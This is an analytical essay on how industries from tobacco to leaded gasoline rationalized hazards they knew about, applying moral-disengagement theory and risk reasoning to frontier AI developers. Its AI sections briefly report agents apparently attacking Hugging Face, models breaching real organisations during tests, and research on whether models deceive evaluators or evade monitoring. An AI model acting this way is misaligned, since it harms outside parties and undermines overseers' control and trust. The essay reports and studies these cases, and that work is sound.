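# Arguments firms have used to justify hazards they knew about, and their return in frontier AI

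## What counts as a rationalization, and how to test one

Companies that sell dangerous products usually give similar reasons for continuing to sell them, whatever the industry. Makers of cigarettes, leaded gasoline, asbestos, vinyl chloride, cars and opioids all had evidence at some point that something they sold was injuring or killing people, and many kept selling it. They said that the science was unsettled, that the product did more good than harm, that the law allowed it, that customers had chosen the risk, or that a less scrupulous competitor would take the market. Sociologists and psychologists have catalogued such arguments since the 1950s, mostly to explain how people who think well of themselves can do harm. They have spent less effort on checking whether any of the arguments is correct. That question matters again now that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence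 (AI) systems offer similar reasons for making products they themselves call dangerous.

### The terms

A hazard is a property of a product or activity that can cause serious harm. A firm's product or activity can be hazardous without the firm knowing it. Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, can cause a rare liver cancer, but manufacturers used it for decades before anyone linked it to the cancer in workers who cleaned the reactors.

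A denial is a claim that the harm does not exist or that the product does not cause it. In the best-known case, the tobacco industry disputed for years that nicotine is addictive and that smoking is a major contributor to lung cancer (Bandura, 2002, *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*).

Someone who offers a justification admits the harm, or at least the risk of it, but claims that the act was right. Defenders of leaded gasoline in 1925 could hardly deny that the additive was poisonous, since it had killed workers in the plants, but they argued that the country needed the fuel savings. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies some or all of the blame. A foundry owner in the 1930s would be making an excuse if he regretted that his men had breathed silica dust but added that his trade association had assured him it was harmless.

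A rationalization is a reason someone gives for conduct they adopted on other grounds. Bandura describes an American arms dealer, Frank Terpil, who supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. When asked whether he had any qualms, Terpil replied that the people at Dow Chemical surely had not thought about the consequences of selling napalm. He is unlikely to have considered Dow's example before he took Amin's order.

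Denial, justification and excuse describe what a person claims, while "rationalization" describes how the person came to claim it. A statement can therefore be both a justification and a rationalization, and can even be a good reason. Terpil's was not a good reason, because although he may have been right about Dow, Dow's indifference would not excuse his own.

### Why a selfish motive does not refute an argument

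A chlorine manufacturer stands to profit from saying that chlorinated drinking water saves lives, but the claim is true. Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. People are most tempted to commit it when the speaker has behaved badly, so it is a particular risk when judging the industries discussed here.

Motive does matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word. If a company reports that its own tests found no danger, and nobody else can repeat the tests, then its interest in the result is a reason to discount the report. *Corporate Strategies*, a project description from the University of California, San Francisco, refers to many studies that link industry funding with biased research. Once outsiders can check the premises, the motive no longer matters and the argument should be judged on those premises. Likewise, a sincere and public-spirited executive can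 still make a bad argument.

### Two lists of ways around a norm

In 1957 the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza published *Techniques of Neutralization*, an article about juvenile delinquents. Some criminologists of the time thought that delinquent boys lived by a code of their own, more or less the reverse of respectable morality. Sykes and Matza doubted it. The boys often felt guilt, and they drew lines around whom they would rob, which suggested that they accepted the ordinary rules and needed some way of getting past them. The article lists five:

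- denial of responsibility: he fell in with bad company;
- denial of injury: he only borrowed the car;
- denial of the victim: the shopkeeper is a cheat and had it coming;
- condemnation of the condemners: the police are crooks themselves;
- appeal to higher loyalties: he could not let his friends down.

Sykes and Matza thought that such ideas often come before the act and help make it possible. Firms use similar ones. They blame the worker who would not wear his mask, much as a delinquent says the shopkeeper had it coming, and they appeal to the interests of shareholders or the nation as he appeals to loyalty to his friends.

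Bandura's longer list comes from his theory of self-control. People adopt standards of right and wrong, watch their own conduct, and hold back from acts for which they would condemn themselves. But this restraint works only when something activates it. Bandura describes eight mental steps by which people keep it inactive, which he calls "moral disengagement."

| Mechanism | What the person does | An example from Bandura |
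|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harmful act as service to a worthy cause | Soldiers come to see killing as the defence of their country |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act or its result a harmless name | The nuclear industry's term for an explosion was "energetic disassembly" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | Defenders of the Vietnam War weighed its destruction against life under Communism |
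| Displacement of responsibility | Treats an authority as the real author of the act | Nazi prison commandants claimed that they were carrying out orders |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Divides the act among so many people that nobody feels answerable | A prison guard at executions strapped the convict's legs to the chair and did no more |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids, plays down or disputes the evidence of harm | The tobacco industry disputed the evidence on lung cancer |
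| Dehumanisation | Regards the victims as less than human | Greek torturers called their victims "worms" |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims or the circumstances responsible | Attackers describe their violence as a defence against provocation |

Appeals to worthy causes, euphemisms and flattering comparisons mostly produce justifications. Displacing responsibility onto others or diffusing it among many people produces excuses, and distorting the consequences produces denials. Diffusion perhaps suits a large company best. In Bandura's account of the cigarette business, each group was practising an ordinary profession. Chemists found that ammonia speeds the body's absorption of nicotine, advertisers targeted young people, film actors took fees to smoke on screen, and legislators exempted nicotine from the drug laws.

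Both lists were first used to describe individuals, but a company has no conscience to suppress. In *The suspension of morality in organisations*, Fida et al. (2024) try to address this with the concept of organisational moral disengagement, which is meant to explain how organisations foster unethical conduct among the people in them.

### Finding the mechanisms in company papers

*Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (White, Bandura and Bero, 2009) is the most direct attempt to look for Bandura's mechanisms in industrial records. The study arose because some universities were considering whether to refuse research funds from tobacco companies, while others worried, as UCSF explains, that a ban on one funder would lead to bans on the rest. To find out whether the tobacco industry was really different, the study aimed to compare how lawyers, executives, scientists and other employees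 in several industries had justified what they did with research.

White, Bandura and Bero used internal documents and public statements from four industries: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride, and trades that produce silica dust, which causes the lung disease silicosis. The tobacco papers came from an online archive of company memos, including those of Brown & Williamson and Philip Morris. For the other three industries, the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz supplied papers they had collected for their own books. The sources include a speech to a 1936 conference on silicosis, a 1957 letter from the Lead Industries Association to the head of a laboratory that studied lead, and a 1977 letter from Shell to the chemical manufacturers' association.

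The researchers then coded this material, marking passages that fit one of a fixed set of categories. They used Bandura's modes of disengagement, for which he had written a coding manual in 2006. These included disparaging critics as well as blaming victims, so they covered Sykes and Matza's condemnation of the condemners. Each of the four industries used all but one of the modes.

This is decent evidence that the tobacco industry was not unusual in how it talked, but it has limits. The documents concern the industries' dealings with research, so the study is not a full survey of the reasons firms gave for staying in business. All four industries had harmed people's health, and there is no comparison group of firms that withdrew a dangerous product or made a safe one, so the study can't show whether the mechanisms are a sign of bad conduct or just of being criticized. The study also tests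 Bandura's theory using his own manual, and he is a coauthor. That is normal in psychology, but an independent replication would still be useful.

A more important limit here is that coding cannot show whether an argument was sound. Suppose a vaccine causes a severe reaction in one person in a million and prevents thousands of deaths. A manufacturer who says so is presenting a harmful practice as serving a worthy purpose, so a coder would have to mark the passage even though the manufacturer is right.

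Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, press a version of this objection against the whole theory. A widely used questionnaire treats a child's agreement that it is all right to fight to protect friends as a sign of moral disengagement. Another study, co-authored by Bandura, counted the view that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes as another sign. Dahl and Waltzer point out that someone who approves of the D-Day landings is hardly suspending morality to protect their self-respect. When principles conflict, people rank them, even in hypothetical dilemmas where they have nothing to gain, and many feel torn about their answers.

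Dahl and Waltzer also think that tobacco executives' public statements are poor evidence of an untroubled conscience, because people defending themselves against lawsuits seldom voice regret. That seems right, though it is a weaker objection to White, Bandura and Bero, who also had internal papers. But the objection concerns only what the executives felt. An executive who agonised over two principles and then chose to keep selling cigarettes may have been morally engaged throughout and still have had the weaker argument.

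According to *Moral Disengagement*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, reasoning plausibly plays a part in most of Bandura's mechanisms and is probably central to moral justification, displaced responsibility and the blaming of victims. If so, these mechanisms produce arguments whose premises and conclusions other people can examine.

The lawyer Barbara Freese comes closer to that kind of examination in *Industrial-Strength Denial* (2020), which compares eight industries: the slave trade, radium, cars, leaded gasoline, ozone-depleting chemicals, tobacco, investment banking and fossil fuels. This range is useful because the same defences appear even in industries without a toxic product. But she chose her cases for their denials, so they don't show how often an industry under attack has been right.

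### Three tests

The arguments can be put to three questions.

1. Was the factual premise true, on what the firm knew?
2. If it was true, does it support carrying on unchanged, or only something less?
3. Did the firm act as it would have acted if it believed the argument?

In a hypothetical case, a company makes a solvent that damages the liver and says hospitals have no other way to sterilise certain instruments.

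The answer to the first question depends on the evidence the company had at the time and what it could easily have found out. A substitute that a rival discovered ten years later is irrelevant. Bandura observes that people in authority often arrange not to know things, and avoid asking obvious questions whose answers would incriminate them. If management had rejected a proposal from the company's chemists to search for substitutes, the company's ignorance would be no defence.

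If there really is no substitute for the solvent, that supports selling it to hospitals, but not selling it to furniture strippers or leaving the warning off the drum. A firm nearly always has options between carrying on unchanged and stopping altogether, such as warnings, ventilation, fewer customers, slower growth or compensation. Bandura notes that people who defend harm by its benefits rely on two judgements, that milder options would not work and that the harm prevents more suffering than it causes. The judgement about milder options gets less attention but is often the weaker of the two, and it is the one the second question tests.

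The third question is whether the company acted as if it believed its own argument. If it did believe it, it would sell the solvent mainly to hospitals, pay for research into a replacement, and welcome one when somebody found it. If it lobbied to keep the replacement off the market, the argument was a rationalization. Conduct is a better guide than guesses about belief, because a company's staff may believe many different things, while its budget and sales records show a single course of action. The inference is not certain, since firms are sometimes too disorganised, or too frightened of competitors, to act on what their managers believe.

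An argument fails, whoever makes it, if its premise is false or supports only a more limited course of action. A firm's insincerity counts against the firm but doesn't weaken the argument, since hospitals that need the solvent need it whether or not the manufacturer cared.

### What AI developers say about their own hazards

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In October 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, with DeepSeek and several other Chinese firms some way behind. Tobacco companies kept much of what they knew in private files, but AI developers publish a good deal of what they know, partly in "system cards", the reports released with a new model on what its developer found in testing. Outsiders can therefore start answering the first question without waiting for a lawsuit.

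The most concrete admissions concern computer intrusion. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic conceded in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons.

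Some of the hazards have already caused harm. OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, was likely behind a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI systems improving their own successors "is starting to happen across the industry".

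In September, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Most of the detailed admissions come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes them the easiest companies to criticise, but a competitor that publishes less may have the same hazards.

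## "The science is not settled"

The argument's premises are that nobody has proved that the product causes harm and that nobody should restrict a product without proof. The firm concludes that it may carry on. It only has to claim that its critics haven't proved harm, which is much easier to defend than claiming that the product is safe. If the argument were sound, it would cover any product whose dangers are slow to appear, rare or hard to trace, for as long as some researchers disagreed about them.

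A firm can honestly say that the science is not settled. It can also manufacture the doubt by paying people to find fault with evidence it does not want the public to believe, or claim ignorance in public after its own staff have told it that the product is dangerous. Its public statements may be identical in all three cases.

The dispute over second-hand smoke mixed honest doubt with manufactured doubt. A European study published in 1998 put the extra risk of lung cancer for non-smokers married to smokers at 16%. An effect that small could in principle come from diet or some other difference between households, so a careful critic had grounds to question it. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, is severe on the cigarette companies, but she accepts that some of their criticisms of a 1992 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report were valid, and that the agency improved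 the report by answering them. She also quotes notes from a 1988 meeting in London about a Philip Morris plan to set up teams of scientists, with American lawyers among the organisers, to "keep the controversy alive". The valid criticisms deserved an answer whoever made them, but the plan shows that the people behind it were not trying to find out whether second-hand smoke causes cancer.

### "Doubt is our product"

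The best-known document in this history is a nine-page proposal from 1969, found in the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, a page in an online encyclopedia about public relations, the plan was to print text about smoking and health inside cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. The company later developed such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

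The memo is good evidence that its author meant to spread doubt, but we can't infer much from it about what he knew. People often read the phrase as a confession that the company knew cigarettes caused cancer, which goes a little too far. SourceWatch guesses that the author was a brand marketing supervisor, and a list of objectives filed beside the proposal describes the link with lung cancer as a "false conviction". He may well have believed that.

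Evidence of what tobacco companies knew privately comes from the writings of their scientists and lawyers. The historian Richard Kluger recounts that in November 1961 a Philip Morris research manager named Wakeham told the company's research committee that his laboratory had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel assessed the damage that a coming report by the US Surgeon General might do. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, his paper indicates that top executives knew about the dangers of smoking by then, six years before anyone at the company proposed to sell doubt.

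A firm that really thought the science was unsettled would want more information and would expect its own data to help its case. Tobacco companies had promised to support research in a 1954 advertisement, the "Frank Statement". In a paper quoted in SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem*, Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, asked how a company that pleads "not proven" can justify withholding its own data on the ground that publication might hurt its business. In 1972 a public relations man at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", in a memo that SourceWatch also quotes. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that its affiliate British American Tobacco should "cease producing information" abroad that could help people suing the company,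 according to Bero.

The argument lasted longest in court. Milberger, Davis, Douglas and colleagues (2006), in *Tobacco manufacturers' defence against plaintiffs' claims of cancer causation*, read the available defence transcripts from 34 injury suits, all but one of them fought between 1986 and 2003. They sorted the companies' arguments into seven kinds:

- science has not proved that smoking causes lung cancer;
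- the plaintiff did not have lung cancer;
- the plaintiff had a type of lung cancer that smoking does not cause;
- tobacco can cause this cancer but did not do so here;
- another company's cigarettes were to blame;
- other risk factors reduce or remove the company's responsibility;
- the plaintiff knew the risks and chose to smoke.

As the tobacco companies began to admit publicly that smoking causes disease, their lawyers relied less on the claim that science had proved nothing and more on other risk factors and free will. Milberger and colleagues sum up the new position as "Yes, smoking causes lung cancer, but not in people who sue us". This is not entirely fair, because a company can consistently accept that smoking causes most lung cancer and deny that it caused one man's rare tumour, and sometimes the denial will be correct. Several members of the team also disclose that they had served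 as expert witnesses in tobacco suits.

The claim that science had proved nothing is hard to reconcile with the claim that the plaintiff knew the risks. The historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), describes the combined defence as "everyone knew but no one had proof". Both claims could be true, since people can correctly believe something before anyone has proved it, but tobacco companies that made both were applying two standards of evidence. They expected smokers to quit because of what everyone knew, while manufacturers with their own laboratories could keep selling cigarettes until someone produced proof.

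### Kehoe's rule

Cigarette makers had to contest evidence that outsiders had already gathered, but the lead industry managed for decades to face very little such evidence. Robert Kehoe was a physician whom General Motors hired in 1924 to investigate poisonings at the plants that made tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded gasoline. At a conference on the additive in 1925, he promised that its makers would stop distributing it "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual hazard. Until then, he said, nobody should throw away so useful a material "on the basis of opinion". A New York hospital doctor at the conference suggested the reverse, that the companies should withhold the additive until somebody had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. His proposal failed, and Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes how Kehoe's position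 became the working rule for lead in the United States. In effect, the public had to presume that leaded gasoline was safe until someone proved it harmful.

The rule benefited the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, whether or not lead in exhaust was harmful. If it was harmless, the company had been right to sell the additive. Otherwise, the company could keep profiting for the many years it would take to prove harm, while the public bore the risk.

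Defenders of leaded gasoline could report no evidence of harm to the public partly because hardly anyone outside the industry had looked for it. In 1926 a committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and asked for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice that the industry, not the taxpayer, should pay for it. The industry built Kehoe a laboratory, paid most of his salary and financed most of his research, and he later called the laboratory the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. According to the European Environment Agency, virtually no independent research followed for several decades.

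In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe's claims that some lead in the body was normal and that people could safely breathe air containing about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. Patterson estimated that air had held 0.0005 micrograms before industry and that city air now held more than 1, about 2,000 times as much. He also estimated that Americans' bodies held at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe's "normal" level was the usual level among people who had all been exposed. By the early 1970s American gasoline contained over 270,000 tons of lead a year. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, observes that adding lead to gasoline took two years and removing it took 60.

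### What Exxon's scientists expected

Exxon's case is unusual because anyone can compare what its scientists expected with what happened. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature projections, dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, usually with academic partners.

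Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the record within statistical error, or 10 of 12 (83%) if projections from the same graph or table count as one. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government models averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming that the temperature would not change. The company's own models averaged 72%, while the projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66%.

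Exxon's scientists reported uncertainty of about 21% either way, compared with 16% for independent academics, but their range did not include zero warming. They also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, which is roughly what happened. But the company's public approach, according to a 1988 internal memo, was to "emphasize the uncertainty". In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor was still questioning what drives the climate.

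Five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could read, so Exxon did not hide all of this research. An accurate forecast alone does not prove knowledge, because a guess can turn out right, and the earliest projection was too high. But the company's scientists agreed with independent scientists on both the rate of warming and the margin of error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and others can redo their calculations from published records. Exxon could have argued honestly that warming was likely and that the world should burn oil anyway, and the public could have judged that argument on its merits.

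### How much proof does action need?

The other premise, that action needs proof, would be false even if every one of these firms had been honest. Lead manufacturers defended it before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The EPA had ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in steps, under a law that covered additives which "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that the law required proof of actual harm.

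Such proof would have been almost impossible to get. People take in lead from food, old paint and air, and nobody can tell where the lead in their blood came from. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that when the agency first proposed a health-based rule in 1972, the official who drafted it had trouble finding scientists who would support it publicly. The judges ruled for the agency. They held that a significant risk of harm was enough, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. In 1980, in a case about workplace benzene, the U.S. Supreme Court required regulators to find that a risk was significant, but did not ask for "anything approaching scientific certainty".

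Those judges were interpreting statutes. The more general reason for rejecting the premise is what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Even if that is true of scientists, a manufacturer still has to decide, because continuing to sell is also a decision.

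Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm if it is, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent all of it. The precaution is worth taking when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a food additive will kill 1,000 people over the next ten years, at an even rate. A safe substitute costs $20 million a year, or $200 million in all, and society would spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. *H* is then $10 billion, and the substitute is worth buying if the chance of harm is above 2%. At 10% the case for buying it is strong, even though there is a 90% chance that the additive is harmless and the money will be wasted.

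The manufacturer may expect to pay compensation for only one death in every hundred. The harm would then cost it $100 million, which is less than the cost of the substitute. Using the substitute would lose the firm money even if the danger were certain, so if it asks for more proof of the danger, that proof would not change its decision.

### When it is reasonable to wait

This does not mean a firm should always act at once. Suppose a one-year study costing $5 million would settle whether the additive kills. We can compare four policies, ignoring interest and assuming that any deaths would stop as soon as the firm stopped using the additive.

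| Policy | Expected deaths | Expected total cost, with deaths at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and never find out | 100 | $1,000 million |
| Switch now, for all ten years | 0 | $200 million |
| Carry on for a year while the study runs, then switch if the additive is harmful | 10 | $123 million |
| Switch for a year while the study runs, then switch back if it is harmless | 0 | $43 million |

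Waiting for the study is better than switching permanently without it, because there is a 90% chance that the study will save nine years of needless expense. So a demand for more research can be sensible when, as here, the result could change the decision and the harm done in the meantime is limited. If the study took three years, the expected cost of waiting would rise to about $319 million, and switching now would be better.

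The cheapest policy, though, is to take the precaution while research continues. Firms that ask for more research usually present research and restriction as alternatives. The economist Jeffrey Harris argues that research is just as compatible with regulation as with delay. He adds that an early step, such as a label or a limit on use, may be partly reversible, while a late one may have to be drastic. Delay also gives firms time to invest more in the existing technology, which makes any later change more expensive. If switching were irreversible, for example because the firm had to scrap its only plant, waiting a year would be the better choice.

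Leaded gasoline fails on these terms. Lead accumulated in people for decades, the industry controlled most of the research, and it is hard to think of a result that would have led it to stop selling the additive. One of the additive's defenders wrote in 1975, in a passage Nriagu quotes, that nobody can be absolutely certain any substance is safe. He was right, and a rule that demanded absolute proof would forbid nearly everything. But even for new medicines, regulators ask the maker only for trials in proportion to what could go wrong.

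### AI developers who announce the danger

The largest AI developers seldom use this argument about catastrophe the way cigarette makers used it about cancer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results that count against their own models, and the heads of both companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Others in the industry call the danger speculative. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies and lobbies on AI policy, complained in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that people who predict catastrophe have no testable hypothesis. Kehoe, as quoted by the Oxford Lead Symposium, had described the hazards of leaded gasoline as "hypothetical in character". The resemblance doesn't show that LeCun or Andreessen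 is wrong, since many hypothetical hazards never materialise. LeCun also has technical reasons for his view, chiefly that he does not expect language models to reach human-level intelligence.

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril thinks the announcements are the industry's defence. His article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), contrasts AI companies with the cigarette executives who decided in 1953 to ask for more evidence. He points out that technology firms still do this for older products. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their services for addiction. On his account, AI executives talk about a future disaster instead, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers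 can control what they have made. He notes that earlier policy papers from Washington and Brussels did not list such a disaster among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

The sequence of events is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weaker rules. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, those who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophe but did not worry less about present harms. Legislators have less time than survey respondents, so the warnings may still take time from other business in parliaments. But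 the warnings don't always help companies avoid regulation. They inspired SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed.

Kayser-Bril's best evidence is that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and none of them observed it. That is a fair reason to doubt their sincerity, though a company that fears its rivals might do the same. But it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. In 1965, when there was no AI industry to protect, the mathematician I. J. Good was writing about machines that might escape human control.

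### What is really in dispute about AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is a good guide to the real disagreements. The experts treat some harms as established, including the use of AI for fraud, sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks. They disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. It is also unclear how much a model helps a novice make biological weapons, since the novice still needs materials and laboratory skill. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may prove useless but rules that wait for strong evidence may come too late.

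This is again the problem of inductive risk, and some developers have handled it better than Kehoe did. The report describes companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025, without waiting for proof of harm, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies still released the models, so the precaution depended on how well the safeguards worked.

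Waiting for better evidence is more defensible for AI hazards that can be corrected later. If a company finds that criminals are using its chatbot for fraud, it can change or withdraw the chatbot, and victims can sometimes win compensation in court. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot get them back. And if people did lose control of an AI system, they might be unable to act on better evidence when it came. "The science is not settled" is therefore a weaker argument for continuing the most dangerous AI work than it was for continuing to sell leaded gasoline, which governments could at least phase out.

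The sceptics can fairly argue, as the lead industry could not, that the probability of catastrophe is a guess. Researchers could estimate a figure like the 10% in the food additive example from animal tests or medical records. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, and informed guesses about extinction run from almost zero to more than half. Multiplying such a guess by an enormous number is a bad way to make policy, because when *H* includes everyone alive, *C*/*H* becomes so small that almost any guess would justify almost any precaution, including one that delayed medicines and caused many deaths.

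It is better to look for evidence about the steps that would lead to a disaster, which also answers Andreessen's complaint. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its evaluators, evades monitoring or attacks systems it should leave alone, as OpenAI's agents appear to have done to Hugging Face's systems in July. Outside bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute run some of these tests, but mostly on models that developers choose to share, so when a developer says the evidence is thin, its own decisions about access are part of the reason for the shortage.

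## "The benefits outweigh the harm"

A firm that admits its product is dangerous can still say that the product does more good than harm. In full, the argument runs:

1. The product does great good.
2. The good exceeds the harm.
3. Nobody can have the good without the hazard.
4. Therefore it is right to sell the product.

Firms mostly defend the first two premises, which are often true, since fuel, cars and medicines do a lot of good. They tend not to state the third, which is usually false.

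Suppose a wood preservative saves the public $100 million a year in rotten timber and causes $20 million worth of illness. Its maker can say that the public is $80 million better off. But another preservative that saved $95 million and caused $2 million worth of illness would leave the public $93 million better off. The maker has compared its product with no preservative, when it should have compared it with the best alternative. The separability test is whether people could have the benefit, or most of it, without the hazard.

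### A "gift of God"

Knock is the noise an engine makes when its fuel burns too abruptly. It limits how far engineers can compress the fuel, and so how much work they get from each gallon. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped knock. General Motors put leaded gasoline on sale in 1923, and the next year it formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey.

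In October 1924, men who made the additive at Standard's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate, and some snatched at imaginary insects. Five died within about a week. Men had already died at General Motors and DuPont plants. Counts differ, but the figures in *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) add up to at least 19 deaths at the three companies. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales, and by May 1925 Ethyl had suspended them everywhere.

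The Surgeon General called the conference at which Kehoe promised to act on proof of harm. It met in Washington on 20 May 1925, and the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records it verbatim. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He said three cubic centimetres of it would make a gallon of gasoline go perhaps 50% further, and his company could not in conscience give that up because of fears. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau answered that it had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned, by her count. A. L. Berres of the American Federation of Labor said unions welcomed progress as long as it did not injure people.

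Howard's case was better than it sounds now, because geologists thought the country might have only 20 or 30 years of oil left. Americans were about to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline that year, and if each gallon really went 50% further, they could have driven the same distance on 8 billion. But the saving depended on high-compression engines that hardly anyone owned. Kovarik (1994) reports in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that in 1922 Midgley was telling people who wrote to him that in an ordinary engine his antiknock compounds could only stop the knock. So in 1925 most of the benefit was a forecast, and there was still time to look for a safer way to get it.

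### What else stopped the knock

A month before the conference, Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available for the purpose. Charles Kettering, his superior and Ethyl's president, named several others at the conference.

| Additive | Share of the fuel needed | Main drawbacks at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 40% | Too little coal to make it from; poisonous |
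| Ethyl alcohol | 10–20% | Dearer than gasoline; small output; Prohibition |
| Iodine | 3% | Scarce, expensive and corrosive |
| Aniline | 2% | Scarce; terrible smell |
| Tetraethyl lead | About 0.08% | Poisonous |

Midgley knew the alternatives well. In October 1921 he had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30% alcohol. When Navy fliers were planning to cross the Pacific, he privately advised them to avoid leaded gasoline, which was still damaging engines, and suggested a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol. A few months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock as well as Ethyl's product or better.

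Kovarik correctly rejects the claim that lead had no alternatives, but the alternatives had serious problems. American distillers made about 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol in 1921, and even a 10% blend with gasoline would have required 1.2 billion gallons in 1925. Benzene was another alternative, but one of Midgley's colleagues estimated that all the coal mined in the country in 1920 would yield only 900 million gallons of it. Alice Hamilton, the Harvard physician who led the case against lead, had herself warned about benzene poisoning in 1922. Adding lead cost about a penny per gallon of gasoline.

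Ethyl could therefore have said truthfully that nothing else was as cheap and plentiful. That might have justified leaded fuel for aircraft, where weight matters most. A Navy officer at the conference said he had no other satisfactory fuel for them. But low cost and ample supply did not justify putting lead in 90% of American gasoline from 1930 to 1976.

Hamilton thought chemists could find something better if they had to. She reminded the conference that Britain had coated the wings of its wartime aircraft with a varnish containing tetrachlorethane, which poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12. Members of Parliament asked about each death, and in 1917, when the country was desperate for fighter planes, its chemists produced a substitute.

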